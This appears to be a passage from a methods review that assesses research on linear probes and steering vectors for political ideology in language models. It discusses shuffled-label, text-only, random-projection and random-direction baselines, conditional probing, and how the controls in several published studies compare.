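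The name-only control does not show whether a probe detects information about who Lee is or his position on a general ideological scale. It shows that a probe can succeed without a political request, but a model with a general scale might place Lee on it every time it processes his name. Both readings could also be true, because a model could first retrieve information about Lee and then use it to place him on the scale.

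If a model represents ideology on a general scale, a probe trained on US lawmakers should rank European politicians without retraining. Nourji trained a separate probe for each legislature and reports no such transfer. The matching head rankings are weaker evidence of a general scale, because a head's 128 numbers can encode American and European ideology along perpendicular directions. Both probes would then do well on the same head, but neither would work on the other's politicians.

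The transfer to news outlets in Kim and colleagues' work is evidence for a general scale, but a model could also have memorised the outlets' reputations. Anonymous policy statements would be a harder test. If a probe trained on lawmakers' names ranked such statements correctly, the model could not be recalling a person. The probe might still be relying on words like "amnesty" or "undocumented", so this test needs a baseline for wording.

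### Classifiers that use only the text

The usual text-only baseline counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or characters. For example, the two-word runs in "secure the border" are "secure the" and "the border". Runs of three to five characters also pick up hashtags, word stems and punctuation habits.

A common weighting, TF-IDF, gives more weight to runs that are frequent in one text and rare elsewhere. In its basic form, the weight of run t in text x is

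w(t, x) = tf(t, x) · log(N / df(t))

where tf is the number of times the run occurs in the text, N is the number of training texts and df is the number of training texts that contain the run. A run that appears in every text has a weight of zero. The researcher then trains a logistic regression on the weights.

For a fair comparison with the probe, the researcher should:

1. Include everything the language model has processed up to the token where the probe reads, including the prompt and any generated text.
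2. Use the same training and test folds as the probe. For tweets, the folds should keep each author's texts together.
3. Build the vocabulary and calculate df from the training texts alone.
4. Choose the length of the runs and the penalty within the training texts.
5. Score both classifiers with the same measure, then resample authors to find the margin of error on the difference.

The congressional tweets Tam uses are public, and an ordinary computer can train this kind of classifier on 190,491 short texts. Tam compares the probe with the model's own answers and with the difference between the party averages. Both comparisons use the language model, so they do not show how well a classifier would do with the words alone.

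A researcher can also remove hashtags, account handles and politicians' names from the tweets, then rerun the language model and the text classifier. A large drop in both scores would mean that these cues supplied much of the signal. Wording could still explain the scores if they drop only slightly, because ordinary vocabulary can also reveal an author's party.

Tam's steering experiments suggest that the probe's direction contains some of each party's style and sources as well as its positions. Tam pushed the model's activations left or right along the direction while the model completed prompts on contested issues. For "Medicare for All would", the leftward and rightward completions took opposite positions. For "Repealing Obamacare would", both argued against repeal, but the leftward completion quoted the Democratic senator Harry Reid and the rightward one cited medical associations. These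 are only examples, but in the second case steering changed the sources and not the position.

If a text classifier matches the probe, the model may still represent ideology, but the probe's score is no evidence that it does. If the probe does clearly better, something is easier to decode from the model's activations than from the n-grams. That could be a political judgement, or just the knowledge that two different words mean the same thing, which a classifier trained only on the tweets would have to learn from them.

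### Controls for nationality and blame

Two studies from outside politics show how these controls work together and how easily a text-only baseline can be unfair. In *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states*, Jackson, Li and Edelstein (2026) had Google's Gemma 3 4B write 270 introductions to research articles, one for each combination of 45 writing tasks and six academic personas, three British and three Chinese. They averaged the activations over the generated tokens of each text and trained a probe on these averages to predict the persona's nationality.

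| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probe at layer 18, cross-validated | 0.968 |
| Probe at layer 18, 54 held-out texts | 1.000 |
| Probe with shuffled labels, mean of 100 shuffles | 0.499 |
| Classifier on one- and two-word runs, cross-validated | 0.371 |
| Classifier on one- and two-word runs, 54 held-out texts | 0.463 |

Jackson and colleagues report a "selectivity" of 0.469, defined as true accuracy minus shuffled accuracy. They also trained the probe on one family of writing tasks and tested it on another. Accuracy exceeded 0.84 in five of the six combinations and was 0.589 in the other. They conclude that neither the wording of the prompts nor the vocabulary of the texts fully explains the signal.

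The text classifier used only the generated text, so it does not support that conclusion for the prompts. The prompt stated the persona's nationality, and the model could attend to it while writing every word. The activations may therefore have encoded little more than the instruction to write as a British or Chinese academic. A text classifier that also received the prompt could have scored perfectly from the stated nationality. A study that asks a model to write as a Republican or a Democrat would have the same problem.

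The accuracy of 0.371 is also suspicious, because guessing would give 0.5. The way the texts were divided into folds probably explains it. Each writing task produced three British and three Chinese texts, which presumably shared much of their vocabulary. When a British text was in the test fold, the training data could contain at most two other British texts on that task but up to three Chinese ones, so a classifier that relied on the task's vocabulary would tend to predict "Chinese". Keeping all six texts from a task in the same fold would remove this bias. The low score is therefore weak evidence that the texts contain no cues to nationality.

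*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* ran its controls on the same folds as its probes. Five language models judged how much a character in a story was responsible or to blame for a bad outcome, and probes predicted properties of the story, such as whether the character had acted intentionally.

Probes trained on shuffled labels stayed near the chance level of 50 per cent. In most layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, the probes beat a text classifier that used runs of three to five characters from the story. The study does not claim this for its two smallest models, and it notes that the probes did not do better in every model and layer.

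This text classifier also had less information than the main probes. It used only the story, while the probes read the activation just before the model's verdict, after the model had written out its reasoning, which might have mentioned intention directly. But the probes did not need the written reasoning, since probes at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, were correct 73.8 per cent of the time on average, compared with 71.1 per cent just before the verdict.

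The third control was a *random projection*. At each layer, the study multiplied the activation z, which has d numbers, by a random matrix R with d rows and 64 columns:

z̃ = Rᵀz

The study then trained the same kind of probe on the 64 resulting numbers. The original probes generally did better. The study calls this control a test of compression, not a chance baseline, because each of the 64 numbers still mixes real information from the activation.

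For a political probe, a random projection indicates how widely party is spread through the activations. Suppose the activations for Tam's tweets varied equally in all 4,096 directions at layer 18. Projecting them onto 64 random directions would shrink the distance between the parties by a factor of √(4,096/64), or 8. Tam reports a distance of 1.94 standard deviations along the probe's direction, so about 0.24 would remain, and the AUC would fall to around 0.57. Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, and party differences in the high-variance directions survive the projection. An AUC well above 0.57 would therefore suggest that the parties differ in those directions.

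### What the activations add to a baseline

Subtracting a baseline's score from the probe's score can hide information that only the activations provide. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, proposed giving the baseline's information to the probe as well. With φ(X) for the activation and B for the baseline's features, the usual comparison is

Perf(φ(X)) − Perf(B)

where Perf is a probe's score on test data. Conditional probing instead calculates

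Perf([B; φ(X)]) − Perf([B; 0])

The brackets mean that the researcher joins the two lists of numbers and trains one probe on the result. In the second term, zeros replace the activation. The score therefore measures only what the activation adds to B, and does not fall if the activation lacks something B already provides.

Suppose a researcher tests 1,000 tweets, half from each party (the numbers are invented). In 600 of them, a hashtag identifies the party. The other 400 have no hashtag, but their tone is a partial clue. A baseline that uses only hashtags gets the 600 right and half of the rest right by guessing, for 80 per cent accuracy. The activations encode tone but not hashtags. A probe on them gets 300 of the 400 right and half of the 600 right by guessing, for 60 per cent.

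| Input to the probe | 600 tweets with a hashtag | 400 tweets without | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashtags | 600 correct | 200 correct | 80% |
| Activations | 300 correct | 300 correct | 60% |
| Both | 600 correct | 300 correct | 90% |

Simple subtraction gives −20 points, which wrongly suggests that the activations are useless. Conditional probing gives +10 points because the activations help with the tweets that the hashtags leave undecided.

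If the researcher measures performance by cross-entropy loss, the result estimates

H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, φ(X))

Y is the label and V is the family of probes, such as all linear ones. H_V is the uncertainty about the label that remains after the best probe in V uses the inputs. In the example, hashtags leave 0.4 bits of uncertainty per tweet. Adding the activations lowers this to about 0.32 bits, so the activations contribute about 0.08 bits.

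Hewitt and colleagues limit the family of probes because the comparison would be pointless without a limit. An encrypted document contains as much information about its topic as the readable version, but an ordinary classifier can use only the readable version. Similarly, activations contain no information that is absent from the full text, so a positive result means the model has put the information into a form the probe can use. Even a network with random weights can do this to some extent, so researchers should repeat the calculation on an untrained model.

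The original conditional probing experiments used word vectors as the baseline and grammatical labels as the target. Subtracting the baseline gave 0.20 bits of part-of-speech information for ELMo's first layer and 0.16 for its second, while conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. About half of the apparent decline between the layers therefore came from losing information that the word vectors already supplied. For sentiment, which may be closer to political slant, conditioning on the word vectors made almost no difference.

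Adding activations can lower performance when data is limited, because the probe may overfit, even though it could in theory set their coefficients to zero. This is a real risk when the researcher joins thousands of n-gram weights to 4,096 activation values. One remedy is to use a single number as B, the text classifier's predicted probability that the author is a Republican. For the training tweets, this number has to come from a classifier that was not trained on the same authors. Otherwise it will be more accurate on the training data than on the test data, and the probe will give the activations too little weight.

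The baseline B can also be a known fact, such as party for the lawmakers in Kim and colleagues' study. Their best probes have an R² of about 0.82, while party alone would reach roughly 0.90 by the earlier estimate, so subtracting the baseline gives −0.08. Conditional probing would show how much of the remaining 0.10 of the variance, which lies within parties, the activations can predict.

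## Judging a published political probe by its controls

Most of what a reader needs to judge a probe's score is in the paper's methods section and appendix. Five details matter most, and it helps to check them in this order because each affects how to interpret the next.

1. Find the unit of the split. The test examples can be new people, new topics or just new texts by familiar authors. If a paper mentions cross-validation without naming a unit, it probably divided the texts at random.
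2. Count the probes. Multiply the number of heads or layers by the number of penalties, prompts and methods, then check whether the researchers chose the best probe on the same data that produced its score.
3. Work out what determines the label. It may be the author, the outlet or the instruction that produced the text. Anything that fixes the label completely is a shortcut the probe could have learned.
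4. Compare the score with each baseline, and check that the baseline had the same advantages. Shuffled runs need the same search over heads, and a text classifier needs the same input as the language model.
5. Match the claim to the evidence. A score above the shuffled baseline shows that something linked to the label is decodable. Claims about ideology as distinct from party, about what training added or about a general political scale each need a further test.

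To test Llama's lawmaker probes outside the United States, Kim and colleagues applied them, without retraining, to prompts that named 411 political parties, and compared the predictions with left-right scores from the Manifesto Project. The correlation was 0.531 overall. It exceeded 0.84 in New Zealand, Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom, but was weak or even negative in some other countries. These results suggest that the scale extends beyond US politicians, at least to countries with similar politics. However, a party name such as "Labour" or "Conservative" can itself indicate the party's position, and Kim and colleagues report no classifier trained on the names alone.

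### What a paper should report at a minimum

With the following details, readers can check the rival explanations for themselves:

- the unit of the split, and the number of different people, outlets or topics on each side;
- every head, layer, token position, penalty and prompt that the researchers tried, and the data they used to choose among them;
- the mean and range of at least 19 shuffled runs, each with the full search;
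- the score on unseen authors or outlets, if any of them supplied more than one text;
- the correlation within each party, if the claim is about ideology;
- the score of a text-only classifier on the same folds, and of a name-only control if the prompts contain names;
- the score on several untrained copies of the model, if the claim is that training created the representation;
- the effect of random directions and the share of incoherent outputs, if the researchers also steered the model.

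Shuffled runs, grouped splits, within-party correlations and text classifiers need only activations and texts that the researcher already has. The other baselines require new runs of the language model.

### Probes for four political dimensions

A single left-right axis can mix positions that do not belong together, as when a party combines nationalism with redistribution. In *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025) therefore trained separate probes for economic, diplomatic, civil and social questions. They collected 970 news headlines from AllSides and had GPT-4o write left- and right-leaning statements about each, about 10,000 in all. They told GPT-4o which side to take and which concept to support, such as a progressive tax or a flat tax. The concepts came from 8values, an online political quiz.

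Hu and colleagues read the last token at every layer of eight open models with one to eight billion parameters. At the best layer, logistic regression averaged between 92 and 96 per cent accuracy across the four dimensions, depending on the model. A probe using the difference between the average left and right activations did worse, at 64 to 92 per cent. Civil questions, which included guns, abortion and free speech, were the hardest for logistic regression in all eight models.

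One weakness is that the concept determines the label. Every statement that GPT-4o wrote in support of a flat tax, for example, is labelled right-leaning. There are only 50 concepts on each side, so a classifier that only counts words could probably learn to recognise many of them. Hu and colleagues don't report a text-only classifier or say whether they kept statements about the same concept or headline together when splitting the data. The concept is also the natural type for a control task, in which every statement about flat taxes would get the same random label.

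For these tests, Hu and colleagues also added the words "The leaning is" after each statement. This prompts the model to name a political leaning next, so the probe may be decoding the model's upcoming answer. Decoding that answer is legitimate, but it doesn't show that the model represents the leaning when the prompt doesn't ask for it. A control could end with a request for something else, such as the statement's length.

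The study appeared at the AAAI conference in 2026. Its best evidence that the probes did not just fit GPT-4o's wording comes from a second test set, based on the 8values questionnaire and an AllSides exercise in rating bias. The four specialised probes stayed accurate on this set, while a probe trained on a single left-right axis did worse. But the set is not fully independent, since 8values had also supplied the training concepts and AllSides the headlines.

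### From lawmakers' names to their portraits

In *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Zhang (2025) used Kim and colleagues' method to test whether a direction learned from lawmakers' names would also affect other political tasks. Zhang trained ridge probes on the attention heads of LLaMA-2 7B, LLaMA-3.1 8B and Qwen-2.5 7B, again with scores from the 116th Congress, and used the best heads to steer each model.

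Zhang (2026), in a master's thesis also called *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, repeated these experiments and extended them to images. Qwen3-VL, a model that processes images and text, turns each part of an image into a token that passes through the same layers as words. Zhang trained probes on names, then applied them to the image tokens of 550 official portraits of members of Congress. Each portrait's average score correlated with the member's DW-NOMINATE score at 0.54. For 1,367 images that members had posted on Twitter, with scores averaged by member, the correlation was 0.58.

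With 550 portraits, a correlation of 0.54 is far larger than chance would produce. But the portraits show members of the same Congress whose names and scores were used to train the probe. If the model recognises Mike Lee's face and represents it much like his name, the probe is scoring someone whose score it was trained on. Zhang considers such recognition plausible. Training on the names of half the members and scoring the portraits of the other half would remove the problem.

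Party could also account for the whole correlation. If party explains 90 per cent of the variance in DW-NOMINATE, the two correlate at about 0.95. A portrait score that correlated with party at 0.57, and contained no other political information, would then correlate with DW-NOMINATE at 0.54. Some of the score's correlation with party could come from gender, since a face usually reveals it and the parties differ in their share of women.

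### Controls reported in five studies

In this table, "not reported" means that the paper doesn't mention the test, though the researchers may have run it. A control task does not apply where each person has only one prompt. The row for Zhang covers the thesis, which includes the earlier text experiments.

| Study | Test examples | Probes compared | Shuffled labels | Control task | Within-party test | Untrained model | Name-only or text-only |
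|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | New people | 1,024 heads, 7 penalties | About 0.15 | Does not apply | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Nourji | New people | Every head | About 0 | Does not apply | Not reported | Not reported | Name-only, 0.68 to 0.77 |
| Tam | New tweets, grouping by author not reported | Every layer | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
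| Zhang (thesis) | Same people in portraits as in training | Every head | Not reported | Does not apply | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Hu and colleagues (preprint) | New statements, grouping not reported | Every layer, 4 dimensions, 3 methods | Not reported | Not reported | Does not apply | Not reported | Not reported |

Tam's lack of a text-only classifier and a split by author matters far more than its lack of shuffled labels. The most useful addition to Kim and colleagues' paper would be a correlation within each party, which they could calculate from their existing predictions. Zhang ranks heads by how well they predict held-out scores but does not report the text probes' scores, so readers can't compare those with any baseline.

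### Steering as an answer to the missing baselines

Kim and colleagues, Tam, Zhang, and Hu and colleagues all used their probes to steer generated text. One might reply that if pushing the activations along a direction changes the politics of the text, the direction must be political and the other baselines are unnecessary. Tam similarly argues that the close match between the direction and its causal effects suggests a real feature of the model's computation rather than a statistical artefact.

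Kim and colleagues replaced each chosen activation x with

x + ασθ

where θ holds the probe's coefficients, σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations, and α sets the strength and direction of the push. A negative α pushes left. They applied this to between 16 and 96 heads at every generated token while three models wrote 1,134 essays on nine issues. GPT-4o rated the slant of the essays, and on a sample of 21 its ratings agreed closely with the average of ten human raters. The printed rating scale gives 7 to strongly liberal text, but the results treat higher ratings as more conservative, so they presumably reversed the scale.

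When Kim and colleagues steered at least 64 heads, the steering strength α correlated with the essays' rated slant at 0.607 in Llama, 0.396 in Mistral and 0.381 in Vicuna. Squaring these figures suggests that steering strength accounts for about 37, 16 and 15 per cent of the variation in ratings. With 189 essays per model, chance would rarely produce a correlation above 0.15.

Steering also worked for two events after Llama's training data ends, a nuclear energy law and a strike by car workers. The correlations were 0.479 and 0.470, though each is based on only 21 essays. The model could not have been repeating opinions about these events from its training data, so the direction affects how it writes about new information.

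This kind of evidence bears on whether the model uses the information, which a probe's score can't show. It also makes it less likely that the probe fitted noise, because there is no reason to expect a direction learned from meaningless labels to move text in the labelled direction. Some of the effects are also selective. Tam found that steering changed the recommended places to live from Austin and Portland to Oklahoma City and Omaha, but produced no partisan difference in advice about cars or home energy. Steering that merely disrupted the model would probably not be selective in this way.

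### Good probes that steer badly

The results of Kim and colleagues suggest that steering can't replace baselines for a probe's score, because higher scores didn't always come with stronger steering. Of the three models, Vicuna had the best probes but responded least to steering.

Llama's layers give a clearer example. Steering the heads in layers 1 to 21 produced a correlation of 0.540 between α and slant, while steering those from layer 22 onward produced −0.022. Yet the late heads predict ideology well. One in layer 26 reaches 0.840, only 0.014 below Llama's best head. Vicuna's best head is also late, in layer 24.

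This has at least two possible explanations. The late heads may contain leftovers from earlier processing that the model no longer needs, or steering so near the end may leave too little computation to change what the model writes. Tam chose layer 18 over the final layer for the second reason. Kim and colleagues also found that steering more heads had more effect, but they don't make clear whether both groups contained the same number. Whichever explanation is right, a head's probe score was a poor predictor of the effect of steering it.

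Another way to test a probe is to remove its direction from the model's activations. Tam did this at layer 18 by setting the activation's component along the partisan direction to zero. The model then completed a prompt about Bernie Sanders with a neutral biography, but it still completed "Medicare for All would" with a conservative argument about physicians' autonomy, and Tam judged that other completions still leaned left. Tam suggests that the model's lean may be spread through its weights, that partisanship may occupy several directions, or that later layers may restore what the intervention removed. Each explanation would mean that the probe's direction is only part of how the model handles partisanship.

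Steering along the same direction also had sometimes unpredictable effects. Expanding the Supreme Court has mostly been a Democratic proposal, but Tam's completion steered left called it a "grave threat", and the one steered right went on to defend the legality of a 13-seat court. Tam used 150 prompts and describes recurring patterns but doesn't count how many completions followed them.

### Which tasks respond

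Zhang's experiments show that the effect of a direction also depends on the task. For bias detection, GPT-4o-mini wrote 240 one-sentence statements in the names of 40 lawmakers, on six issues. The steered models then judged whether each statement leaned liberal or conservative. Zhang averaged the judgements at seven values of α and calculated the correlation between α and the averages for each number of steered heads:

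| Model | 8 heads | 16 heads | 32 heads | 64 heads | 96 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 7B | −0.67 | 0.35 | −0.99 | −0.91 | −0.81 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | −0.98 | −0.99 | −0.97 | −0.72 | −0.85 |
| LLaMA-3.1 8B | 0.88 | 0.43 | −0.55 | 0.94 | 0.83 |

According to the table's caption, a negative value means that steering a model left makes it label more statements conservative, although the printed numerical coding would give the opposite sign. Zhang compares this to a person who moves left and then sees the centre as conservative. The positive values for LLaMA-3.1 mean that steering it left makes it label more statements liberal. Zhang suggests that this is because the model treats ideology and the perception of bias as one dimension.

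Both explanations are possible, but if either sign counts as evidence of a political direction, the sign cannot test whether there is one. With seven points, a correlation must exceed about 0.75 in absolute value to be significant at the 5 per cent level. Five of the fifteen values are smaller than that, including the two that break the pattern within their own model. The difference between LLaMA-3.1 and the other models is more robust.

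Steering hardly changed the models' votes. Zhang asked the models to adopt a liberal or conservative persona and choose between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. With the liberal persona, they favoured Biden at every steering strength. With the conservative persona, rightward steering moved LLaMA-3.1 and Qwen slightly towards Trump but made LLaMA-2 more likely to choose Biden. Zhang suggests that votes may depend on other representations, that the persona in the prompt may outweigh the steering, or that training for helpful and harmless answers may favour Biden. Removing the persona from the prompt would test the second explanation, and repeating the experiment on models without that training would test the third.

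When Zhang asked LLaMA-2 for neutral versions of the statements, strong leftward steering introduced phrases such as "systemic oppression", while strong rightward steering soon made the text incoherent. Hu and colleagues had a similar problem when steering Mistral rightward. A strength of 2 produced an enthusiastic defence of inheritance, but 2.5 produced strings of repeated words.

*Beyond the Surface* (Kabir, Esterling and Dong, 2025) measures how steerable models are as part of investigating "ideological depth", the robustness and complexity of a model's internal political representations. But resistance to steering is ambiguous evidence about a single probe, because the probe's direction may be wrong or the model may be stable.

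### Why steering needs random directions

Strong steering changes a model's text whatever the steering direction represents. Kim and colleagues found that fewer than 40 per cent of outputs were coherent when α was above 30 or below −30. If damaged text loses the model's usual liberal tone, or if steering one way damages text more than steering the other way, ratings of slant will shift for reasons unrelated to politics.

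To measure this, a researcher can replace each head's θ with a random vector of the same length, change nothing else, and repeat the experiment with new vectors. A random vector and its opposite are equally likely, so the correlations will average about zero over many draws. The researcher should therefore look at how widely the correlations spread and how often they reach the result obtained with the original θ. In Kim and colleagues' design, one draw with a fixed number of heads takes 63 essays per model, one for each combination of nine issues and seven strengths. The 19 draws needed for a p-value of 0.05 would take 1,197 essays per model, about as many as the whole original study.

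The baseline matters even more for results like Zhang's. Averaging over 240 statements removes most of the noise, so any intervention whose effect grows steadily with α will give a correlation near 1 or −1, even if the effect is tiny. A random direction could easily do this. A paper should therefore report how far the average judgement moved, alongside how far it moved under random directions.

None of the four steering studies reports a random-direction baseline. Such a baseline would probably not overturn the main result of Kim and colleagues, because all three models moved in the predicted direction. A random vector is also easy to outperform. Directions from probes trained on shuffled labels are a stricter comparison, since those probes are fit to the same activations with the same penalty.

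### Why a successful push does not validate the score

A direction that beats these baselines can still owe its high probe score to features other than ideology. Suppose the model uses one direction for partisan style, and the probe's direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.3 with it. Moving the activation 10 units along the probe's direction then moves it 3 units along the model's. The rest of the probe's direction might respond to authors, hashtags or gender, which could account for much of the score on test data. Steering could still work, because the researcher can increase α until the text changes.

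Party creates the same difficulty. A direction that encodes only party membership would make a model write more like a Republican or a Democrat, and human raters would correctly call the result more conservative or more liberal. Zhang acknowledges that the direction probably mixes ideology with party and the recognition of politicians, but argues that its effects on so many tasks show that the models have fused these things. That may be true, but the same effects would appear if the probe had learned only party and the tasks were sensitive to party.

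Steering could help separate party from ideology if researchers used a probe trained on scores with the party averages removed. They could steer along its direction while the model writes as a Republican. If the text moved from positions like Susan Collins's towards positions like Mike Lee's, and random directions did not have this effect, the probe's direction would carry information about ideology beyond party.
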